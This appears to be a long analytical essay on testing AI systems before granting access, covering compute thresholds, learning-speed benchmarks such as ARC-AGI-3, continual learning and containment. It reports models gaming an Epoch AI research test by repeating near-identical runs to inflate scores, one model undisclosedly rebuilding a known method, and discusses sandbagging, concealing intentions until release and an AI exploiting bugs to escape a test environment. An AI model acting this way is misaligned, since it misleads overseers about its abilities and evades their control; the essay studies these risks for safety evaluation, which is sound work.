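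The best models may already fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling paper. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far less. If his figure includes all the computation the law counts, the threshold would miss many of the advanced models it was intended to cover.

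A new design could make the gap much wider. If it were 1,000 times as efficient as today's models, its developers could use 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the European threshold, to match a model trained with 10²⁶. Byrnes expects a more extreme change, to systems that could be trained on a single gaming graphics card. Regulators could lower the threshold, but the rules would then cover many harmless models built with ordinary methods, and regulators wouldn't know how low to set it until someone had built the efficient design.

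Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this problem. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not pass each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. A more efficient language model would reach the limit sooner, however little computation it used. But a limit on loss has its own gaps. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, and if Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also make a model's loss look worse than it is. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it considers every word with a Z impossible, but could still be as capable as its developers liked.

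The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities and other criteria. But officials must first know that the model exists and have some reason to think it is unusually capable, and a small company with a new design may not yet know how capable its own model is.

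## Testing how well a system learns something new

Developers could measure how well a new design learns instead of predicting what it will know. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person can take up industrial design without anyone re-engineering their brain first. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot also gets better at it within hours. Byrnes expects some future AI design to pick up new fields in the same way. If he's right, a list of what the system can do on the day of the test will be out of date as soon as it has studied something else.

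Byrnes doesn't expect this of language models, but they already have a weak form of this ability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper.

### Potential and actual abilities

*On Potential Cognitive Abilities in the Machine Kingdom* (2013), by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, distinguishes the abilities a machine has from those it could develop. The paper treats potential as a matter of how quickly and how probably a machine would develop an ability, which depends on its surroundings. A newborn baby, for example, can't speak but has a high potential to, because it will very probably learn within a few years, though only if people talk to it.

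Acquirable capability is much the same idea, with a stated budget of training, data and tools in place of the baby's surroundings.

### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet put learning into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He was objecting to the habit of measuring AI by its skill at tasks that developers know in advance. Developers can buy that kind of skill, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice, and still have a program that can't learn anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it got, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. In simplified form, each task contributes

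value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over all the tasks and all the courses of training it might receive. Courses that don't bring it to the required skill level count as zero.

The value is a weight that people choose for each task. Chollet gives weight to tasks that matter to humans, and someone worried about hacking could give it to tasks that resemble hacking. Skill is the average score of whatever the learning produces, such as a program that plays one game.

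Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a task's solution is not supplied by practice. Chollet's example is a program that must label points on a line. During practice, it is given −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program gets it right by storing the practice points and copying the label of the nearest one. If the shortest rule had also worked in the test, the difficulty would have been 0 and the task would have added nothing to the system's score.

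Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest possible solution that the system already contains before it starts, ignoring anything irrelevant to the task. Experience is the new, relevant information the system receives in training. If a fast learner needs ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, the formula counts ten lessons of experience for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one, even if both take the whole course.

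Suppose that systems A and B reach the same skill, and set skill and value to 1. A starts with a tenth of the solution, needs experience worth 0.2 and faces a difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. B starts with half the solution and needs experience worth only 0.1. Its difficulty is lower, say 0.4, because its knowledge covers part of the gap between practice and test. B therefore scores 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.67. B needed half as much experience as A, but its score is a third of A's because it started with much more of the solution.

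Nobody can compute these numbers exactly for a real system. They depend on the length of the shortest program that does a job, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but developers don't have to settle that question to decide about access.

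Testers do have to account for the fact that the formula lowers a system's score for what it already knows. If the task is hacking, B is at least as dangerous as A, since it ends up equally skilled after less training. A slow learner can be dangerous too, if someone gives it enough practice. Chollet defines another quantity, which he also calls potential, that fits the purpose better. It is the highest skill a system could reach on each task after the best possible course of training, which is close to acquirable capability with no limit on the budget. Testers would also want to know how fast the system learns, because that determines how much of its potential someone could bring out within their budget.

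### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles called ARC. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the best-known working test of this kind. It consists of small video games. At each step an agent receives a 64×64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves. The agent gets no description of the objects, no rules and no stated goal, so it has to experiment (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

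The games assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth. It consists of an understanding that the world contains lasting objects and agents with goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays the games, reports 25 public games with 183 levels in total, and another 110 games that the organisers keep private for official tests and competitions.

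*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, measures learning by counting actions, because an agent spends actions both on finding out the rules and on carrying out a plan. For each level that it completes, the agent scores

(human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. The baseline is roughly the middle result among people playing for the first time. If they need 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and an overall score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

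Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. Zeng and colleagues report that the best official score for a frontier model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the figures for the other three models below.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
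|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms. But the other setup allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. It also suits a pre-access test better, because anyone trying to get the most out of a model would keep its reasoning.

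The test setup can make a model's scores misleadingly low, as it did for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by Sol's low scores because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The official setup at the time discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

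Zeng and colleagues got Sol to 95.35% on the same games without changing its weights. Their program has the model write each game's rules as code, check the code's predictions against what happens, and use the code to plan. They also reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which inflates the total somewhat. Even so, a developer who relied on the official score in July would have concluded that Sol could barely learn a new game.

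At Astra's launch, ARC Prize reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics. Whatever the exact percentage, the leading models now work out these games about as efficiently as people do.

AI systems can learn something new without any change to their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that learns during a game only from its context and its own files, where it records confirmed rules, failed hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agent scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics card with no internet access. Testers who wipe a system's files between tasks would miss this kind of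 learning.

Because the games involve no language, developers could give them to a system that has never been trained on text, which makes them more suitable for an unfamiliar design than a chemistry exam. But the games leave out much of what learning can involve. They take far less time than the months a trainee mechanic spends getting to know engines, and they require no reading. Epoch AI, a research group, tests a slower kind of learning by checking whether models improve at a complex board game when they play it repeatedly. The first results suggested that models struggle to improve this way, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026).

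### When the system may already know the answer

ARC Prize points out that models can't memorise games it keeps hidden, but a model could still recognise a familiar type of puzzle. An agent that has read thousands of descriptions of video games may guess at once that a small moving square is the player and a matching shape is the exit. It will then use few actions and get a high score, even though it had little to learn.

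According to Steven Byrnes, any test of learning on the fly faces an obstacle, because the AI might already know how to do whatever task the tester picks. Removing examples of the task from the training data isn't enough, because a system can know how to do things it has never seen. For example, Byrnes notes that almost anyone can imagine a purple colander falling out of an aeroplane and immediately answer simple questions about it. They have never encountered the situation, but they can handle it by applying what they already know, without learning anything new.

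So even if a tester filters out every document about lock-picking, they won't know whether the system learned to pick a lock during the test or worked it out from what it already knew about springs and levers. Byrnes thinks that inventing a new scientific field would be a clear test, since the field can't be in the training data, but that it is too hard to be useful. He tentatively suggests testing whether the system can control a robot's movements or skilfully play games unlike anything in the training data.

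A break-in does the same damage whether the system learned how to do it recently or already knew. The difference matters when developers use a test result to predict how the system will do in other subjects. A system that learned a new game quickly because it was already familiar with video games may be slow to learn virology. Developers could also underestimate a new design if it does badly in its first few games only because it lacks the background knowledge that language models have.

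### Epoch AI's invention test

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test close to Byrnes's high bar. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch AI then compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

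Sol achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck moves scores by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its average by about 1.5 points.

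Sol's small gain seems to have come from older methods it had access to. So, as Byrnes would expect, prior knowledge probably accounted for most of the gain, even though Sol had no access to the target paper.

The test also soon became outdated. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, companies had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. It had also searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO but abandoned the attempt. Neither model matched the original, nor did a model that was given the text of the paper.

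The models fell short even when given the answer, so some of the difficulty lies in carrying out the research, and a model that is good at learning could score low for that reason alone. Inventing a method is also harder than learning one from a teacher. The study is good evidence that these models couldn't yet do this research unaided, but weak evidence that they would be slow to learn hacking from a textbook. It also covers only one invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

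### A sealed learning test

Testers could avoid the ageing problem by inventing the subject. They might design an imaginary computer, with its own instructions, programming language and network rules, and write an eight-chapter manual with exercises. A program could choose many of the rules at random, so that nobody could guess them, and produce a new version for every test. Testers would keep the material in a sealed environment so that it stayed out of later models' training data.

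The system takes a test before it sees the manual and another after each chapter. Each test has new questions, including practical tasks such as fixing a faulty program. Testers give each test to a copy of the system and then delete the copy, so the original can't learn from the test. The system may learn in any way that suits its design, such as keeping notes or changing its weights, within a fixed limit on computation. People study the same chapters and take the same tests. The results in the table are invented.

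| Chapters studied | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 60% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 85% |

If the testers stopped after two chapters, they would think A was a much better learner than B. By the end, A has almost stopped improving, while B has overtaken both A and the people and may still be improving. Testers should look at the whole curve, and extend the manual if a system is still improving when it reaches the last chapter. They should also report the time and cost, because a system might need as many chapters as a person but read them in a minute.

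Keeping the subject secret rules out memorised answers but only partly solves Byrnes's problem. A system that knows fifty real programming languages will learn an invented one faster. The test before the first chapter won't reveal this advantage, because knowing other languages doesn't help anyone guess the new one's rules. The testers could use several subjects, some close to real ones and others very unfamiliar. If the system learns quickly only in the familiar ones, it is probably relying on what it already knew. Human volunteers can have the same advantage, so the testers should recruit both programmers and beginners.

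An invented subject can be too strange to make a useful test. Chollet discusses a theorem that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, which means that a good learner has to make assumptions that suit its world. If the rules of an invented subject are arbitrary enough, a system could fail at it and still be excellent at chemistry, where similar substances tend to behave in similar ways. Removing more prior knowledge from a test may therefore also make it less like anything that someone could use to do harm.

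A system could also sandbag by learning slowly on purpose. The best remedy, training on correct answers, is awkward here because it would teach the system the subject being tested. Testers could train the system on correct answers in one invented subject and then measure how well it learns another.

### From learning speed to dangerous abilities

A steep learning curve on an imaginary computer wouldn't show that a system could learn to attack real ones. To test whether one predicts the other, researchers could measure the curves of perhaps twenty existing systems on invented subjects, then give each system the same amount of material and practice in a real skill it is bad at, such as exploiting a certain type of software flaw, and check whether the systems with steep curves improved more.

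Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, so a simple correlation between the curve and the gain would prove little. The researchers would need to check whether the curve predicts the gain among systems that start with similar hacking scores and similar general ability. They could fit the relationship on fifteen of the systems and use it to predict the gains of the other five. If developers want to use the result for new designs, some of those five should have an architecture that the first fifteen lack.

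ARC Prize and Epoch AI built their tests for other purposes, and neither test shows whether a model's score predicts how quickly it can learn hacking or biology. Faisal reports that the organisers think recent AI proofs in mathematics draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. Breaking into an unfamiliar network plausibly draws on them too, and Astra reached OpenAI's highest level for hacking while setting the record on the games. But that is one model, and Sol is evidence against such a link, because it solved open problems in mathematics while its official score on the games was below 8%.

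The link is most direct when the dangerous ability is AI research itself, because Epoch AI's test already measures part of that work. For hacking and biology, a steep curve would be a good reason to give the system time to study and then test it again. A shallow curve wouldn't justify skipping those tests, because the system may only need a better setup, as Sol did, or more chapters, like system B.

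## Systems that keep learning after the test

Most language models stop changing when their developer finishes training them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, updating one means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. But a fixed model is easier to test, because the weights people use in June are the same ones testers examined in March. A system with continual learning changes while people use it, so by June it may be much more capable than the March tests showed.

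### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes the strongest case that testers could miss the danger from such a system. He expects researchers will eventually replace language models with a design that learns more like a human brain. He guesses this will take 5 to 25 years but says nobody knows. His argument depends on several claims about this design.

The AI that Byrnes describes in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) would learn continually. Besides remembering new facts, it would permanently change its weights, build new knowledge on top of old, and work out things that nobody has shown it. He argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what they would gain from 20 years of work in a field, and that no amount of text in a prompt could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

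A system that keeps learning might fail a task during testing and work out how to do it later. Byrnes imagines one that has never come across cryptocurrency because its training environment didn't mention it. If tested on the subject then, it might score zero. After a day of reading about it and playing with the code, a superhuman version would understand cryptocurrency better than any expert.

It might also need very little computation. Byrnes guesses that training it to human level would take about a thousandth of the computation companies used for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, and most of them would have no testing team.

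Finally, the step from unimpressive to superhuman might be short. Once the design can do something that makes people take it seriously as a route to human-level AI, Byrnes expects developers to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks the transition would take two years at most, and he can't rule out that it would happen within a single training run.

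A language model becomes useful early by copying what people have written. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, had to discover everything for itself. Most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took little more. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to follow the same path, so for most of its development, language models would be better at everything it could do. He thinks it could become superintelligent before its developers had started using it internally.

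Testers have a problem even if only the claims about learning are true, because a system that keeps learning can become more capable than its test results showed, however much computation it uses. The other two claims affect how many groups would need to run tests and how much time they would have.

### A learner with nothing to study

A continual learner that is sealed off from people and data during testing may look weak only because it has had nothing to learn from. To find out what it could become, developers would have to give it textbooks, software, people to talk to and networks to explore, which is the access they are trying to decide whether to grant.

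Even a sealed-off system may become more capable. Byrnes thinks that if someone sealed a "country of geniuses" inside a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in, whoever opened it would find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. AlphaZero learned without human games, and he notes that it overtook centuries of human knowledge in 72-hour training runs.

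But Go is unusually easy to learn in isolation. As one reply to *Foom & Doom 1* points out, a program can play an unlimited number of games, it always gets the result, and losing does no harm. A sealed system can't discover how a real virus behaves by reasoning alone. Hacking is closer to Go, since developers can copy real software into the sealed environment and the system can attack it repeatedly. A sealed learner could therefore become dangerous at hacking while it still looked harmless in biology.

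### Three weeks to the danger level

Suppose testers measure a system's hacking ability by the longest task it can finish, counted in the hours an expert would need, and consider 40 hours dangerous. A new system manages 5 hours, so its developers let it start work. If its ability then doubles every week, it will reach 10 hours after one week, 20 after two and 40 after three. Testers who come back after four weeks will find it at 80.

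The time it takes is

doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ present level)

Under this formula, underestimating how fast the system improves can matter more than underestimating its initial ability. If the testers' first measurement was too low and the system could already manage 10 hours, it would reach the danger level a week earlier than they expected. If they measured its ability correctly but it doubles every two days instead of every seven, it would get there in six days instead of 21.

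Real learning is unlikely to be this regular. A system's learning may slow down as it runs out of things to learn, or speed up if thousands of copies work at once and share what they learn.

### How fast a new design would improve

Ryan Greenblatt, who was first author on the study of password-locked models, replied to Byrnes. He argued that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one, and that early versions of a brain-like design would probably waste a lot of computation. Developers would run them on very large clusters of chips and combine them with language models to get results sooner. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research. That developer would probably be a large company, which is more likely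 to have a testing team.

Greenblatt also interprets the history of Go differently. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computation. He adds that computers took many years to get from the bottom of the human range to the top in chess and Go.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's design might consist of something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found a few of them would have a somewhat capable AI, and might need a lot more work to find the rest. Someone else replied with the example of the steam engine. Inventors developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but if someone takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until the last piece is added.

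Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but he says few people would pay attention at that stage because it couldn't do anything language models can't already do. This is a good explanation of why outsiders might get no warning. It is less convincing for the developers, who could measure how fast each prototype learns and might see later prototypes learning faster long before the system did anything useful.

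Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He also gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, at some point before AI can fully automate AI research. The second possibility may matter more to testers, because such a jump would make last month's test as outdated as one from two years ago, and it could happen inside a company that tests carefully.

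One of the replies supports Byrnes on cost. It estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which cost about $200,000 to run on computer chips in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Many groups can afford to experiment at that price. Byrnes offers little evidence, beyond the fact that brains exist, about whether they will find a design that uses the computation as well as a brain does.

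Developers could also slow down on purpose. Byrnes thinks a group that had a long lead and had kept its algorithms secret could use up that lead on gradual testing. He expects this to gain months at best.

### Whether language models will get there first

Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. Greenblatt gave about a 65% chance that human-level AI, if it arrives before 2035, will come mainly from scaling up language models. In that case, testers would have years of experience with similar systems.

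Those systems might still learn after the test. A post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", meaning that a model could adapt quickly if developers gave it the right, well-organised information. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise predicts that notes, memory and long prompts will give language models a useful kind of continual learning over 2026 and 2027 without changing their weights.

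Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. In the discussion under his 2026 post, a critic asked about a system that fills a database with the contents of 1,000 textbooks nobody has written yet and then uses them. Another brought up the company Sakana's method of training a second network to turn a document into an almost instant update to a model's weights. Neither example met his definition. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that nobody can turn the later training of language models into a real continual learning algorithm, though he doesn't argue for this in the quoted passage.

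He may be right about how these systems differ from brains, but the difference matters less when deciding whether to give a system access. If one of the 1,000 textbooks explains how to break into power stations, the system is dangerous whether it stores the book in a database or in its weights.

The mathematical results of 2026 count against the expectation that language models would level off. In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that an important idea can stay undiscovered for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026, that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every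 step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

OpenAI had already released a solution to another million-dollar problem in September, this one on the equations of fluid motion. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that a mathematician compared AI's success on those equations to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997.

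Byrnes had already qualified his view by then, saying in June 2026 that he regretted using the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs get stronger every year and still aren't going to take over the world. He claims that language models will always lack a certain human ability to figure things out, especially over long periods. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argues that mathematicians could quickly understand AI's recent results using concepts they already had. By contrast, people took about 200 years to build modern number theory.

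Byrnes wrote that before the Riemann proof, which fits his description less well, since Alpöge published 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. Epoch AI's invention test gives his claim some support, because the models fell far short of the human researchers. But Byrnes admits that he finds it tricky to turn his claim into predictions about what language models will or won't do, which makes it hard for new results to prove him wrong.

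His view doesn't justify relaxing developers' tests of language models. He is confident that such models couldn't both wipe out humanity and then build an advanced civilisation of their own, but he only leans towards thinking they couldn't wipe out humanity.

Progress in language models could also leave less time to test whatever comes after them. Greenblatt thinks a sudden jump becomes more plausible as AI takes over more AI research. Byrnes expects humans to do most of the work inventing the next design, but says it hardly matters to him who does.

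### Supplying recorded material

One way to deal with the sealed-learner dilemma is to let information in without letting anything out. Developers could copy textbooks, software and old conversations into the sealed environment, let the system study them for several weeks, and then test it. This would reveal much more than testing a system that had read nothing.

The developers would need extra time and computation, and would have to contain a more capable system at the end. The method works less well for skills that a system learns from people's responses. Byrnes expects a brain-like system that hears something it doesn't understand to ask "huh?", as a person would, but a recording can't answer. A system could read a million arguments without anyone arguing back, so testers might still underestimate how persuasive it would become after a month with real people. Testers could use language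 models to play the people, but they wouldn't know how much of what the system learned from the models would work on humans.

### Freezing the weights

Developers can also stop the system's weights from changing after the test, as they already do with most language models. People then use the same version that testers examined.

A frozen system can't get better at its job. Transformer describes the ability to learn bit by bit as a large part of what makes human workers valuable, so a company that froze its systems could lose customers to one that didn't. The company could compromise by letting a copy learn in a sealed environment, freezing it once a month, testing the frozen copy and then releasing it. Customers would wait up to a month for improvements, plus however long the test took. A commenter under Byrnes's 2026 post thinks it shouldn't be too difficult to turn a continually learning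 system into frozen versions that keep most of its abilities.

A system with frozen weights can still keep notes and look things up, and an agent that could access its own weights and enough computing power might train a copy of itself. Developers who rely on freezing would therefore also have to keep the system away from its weights and the tools for training them.

### Limiting memory

Developers can stop a system from learning through notes by deleting them. But *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that these notes serve the same purpose as the summaries an agent writes when its prompt fills up, which let it continue a long task. If developers delete all the notes and summaries, the agent can only do short tasks. Deleting them only after each task lets the agent do long tasks, but it will repeat the same mistakes next time.

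Developers could instead keep the notes and check them, since people and monitoring software can read text much more easily than they can interpret a change in weights. A test should then include a memory full of realistic notes, because models differ greatly in how they use them. The same post reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

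### Retesting after a set amount of learning

If a system has to keep learning, its developers need to keep testing it. They should schedule the tests by how much it has learned, for instance by counting hours of work across all copies that share what they learn. Together, a thousand such copies get as much experience in a day as one copy gets in almost three years.

How often developers must test depends on the safety margin. For the system whose hacking ability doubles every week, an alarm set at 20 hours, half the danger level, gives them seven days before the system reaches the danger level. If a test takes three days and withdrawing access takes one, they must start a new test at least every three days. An alarm at 10 hours would give them fourteen days, so they could start a test every ten. The lower alarm allows less frequent testing, but it will also stop more systems that would never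 have become dangerous.

Thorough tests take far too long for either schedule. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and this system would have doubled its ability eight times in that period. Developers would have to use quick tests most of the time and run thorough ones only when scores on the quick tests rise sharply.

Testing gets harder still if each customer's copy learns separately. After a few months, a company with 10,000 customers could have 10,000 different systems. If one had become dangerous, testers who checked 300 at random would have a 97% chance of missing it. It would be safer if every copy automatically stopped learning after a set amount and resumed only after passing another test. Customers would notice the interruptions, and the company would have to pay for thousands of tests.

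Developers could also run a sealed copy ahead of the released version, giving it three months of recorded material while the released version is still in its first month. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to know what a large learning system will become after millions of steps is to run those steps. The sealed copy can run them where it can do less harm, although customers may teach the released version something that wasn't in the recordings.

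### Proofs about all possible programs

Some researchers argue that no test could ever be good enough, because mathematics rules it out. The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can correctly say, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof has four steps:

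1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, which can take any program and any input and correctly say whether running them will harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. By giving the new program to the checker, anyone could find out whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T* and *I*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

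Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others don't. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can build a verifier that certifies that a fully general AI will behave safely on all possible inputs.

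These proofs are correct, but they apply to checkers that must work on every possible program. They show that any checker will fail on some program, possibly one designed to defeat it, whereas developers need an answer about only one system. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result does not rule out a method that gives the right answer in some cases. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can contain powerful AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs".

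An example in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper shows the difference. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before it stops. No method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, mathematicians hadn't settled the case of programs with five internal states, because they didn't know whether about 40 of them would run forever. In 2024, an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled the five-state case by proving what each of those programs does, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

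Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They say those methods wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, because it could run any program and would take in the state of the whole world. But people can sometimes rule out a harm by limiting what a machine can reach, without predicting everything it will compute. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can be sure that it won't send an email if it has no network connection.

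A time limit also changes the problem, because the proofs depend on programs that might run forever. Developers can find out whether a system will complete an attack within a million steps from one particular starting point by running it for that many steps. They can't be certain about every starting point because there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, and this limit doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

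An imperfect checker can also be useful if it can return "I don't know". Developers could approve only the systems that it shows to be safe. Rice's theorem allows this, but this approach might exclude almost every useful system, because nobody has a precise definition of harm that a program could check against billions of weights.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes, in response to the same theorem, that developers build guarantees into an AI's architecture from the start. Its example is a guarantee that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. That would be useful, but a system can do a lot of damage before it stops.

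### Arvan's argument about sandboxes

In 2023 the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued, without relying on computability, that good behaviour in a sandbox test is no reason to expect good behaviour afterwards. Such a test shows how a system behaves in a restricted setting. To predict what it will do elsewhere, Arvan says, testers have to know why it behaved as it did. Engineers can learn from a crash test because they know how a car's frame absorbs a collision, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the billions of numbers inside a language model. Arvan compares the model to a teenager who never drinks at home and then leaves for college. He adds that an AI with bad intentions would hide them until its release.

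Arvan is right that testers need some reason to think the test resembles real use, and good behavior in the laboratory is a weak reason when the system may detect that it is in one. But "no reason at all" is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They could rely on their experience because new patients were much like earlier ones. The comparison doesn't extend to a system that hides its intentions, because aspirin can't detect that it is in a trial.

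It helps more with abilities, because testers don't have to depend entirely on the system's cooperation. If several skilled teams try to train a system to hack and all of them fail, that is some evidence about its limits, regardless of its goals.

Arvan's teenager is a better comparison for a system that keeps learning, because students at college change as well as escape supervision. Testers can allow for some of that change by letting a copy of the system learn before they test it. If the copy learns for the equivalent of three months, the test gives evidence about roughly the first three months of use, and the developers should test again or stop the learning before the fourth month.

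## Running the test without exposing people or the internet

A sealed copy can safely study for three months only if it stays sealed. The test itself can be dangerous, because testers switch off filters, train the system to stop refusing and push it to perform as well as it can before they know what it can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The version in the laboratory can therefore be more dangerous than any the public will use.

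### What a container has to do

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how researchers could test an AI that might be at least as intelligent as a person when they don't know its abilities or aims. This is difficult because even a preliminary test to check whether the system is safe to test may be unsafe.

One example is an AI that learns to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. The AI would have no reason to avoid such bugs, since they would be as much a part of its world as jumping. If the software around the game could record an even higher number, the AI might look for bugs there too and, with no goal except points, end up running its own code on a server that can reach other computers.

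Babcock and colleagues expected many systems that recognise a test to try to pass it, and to take control of the test environment if they could. They wanted a container to do six things:

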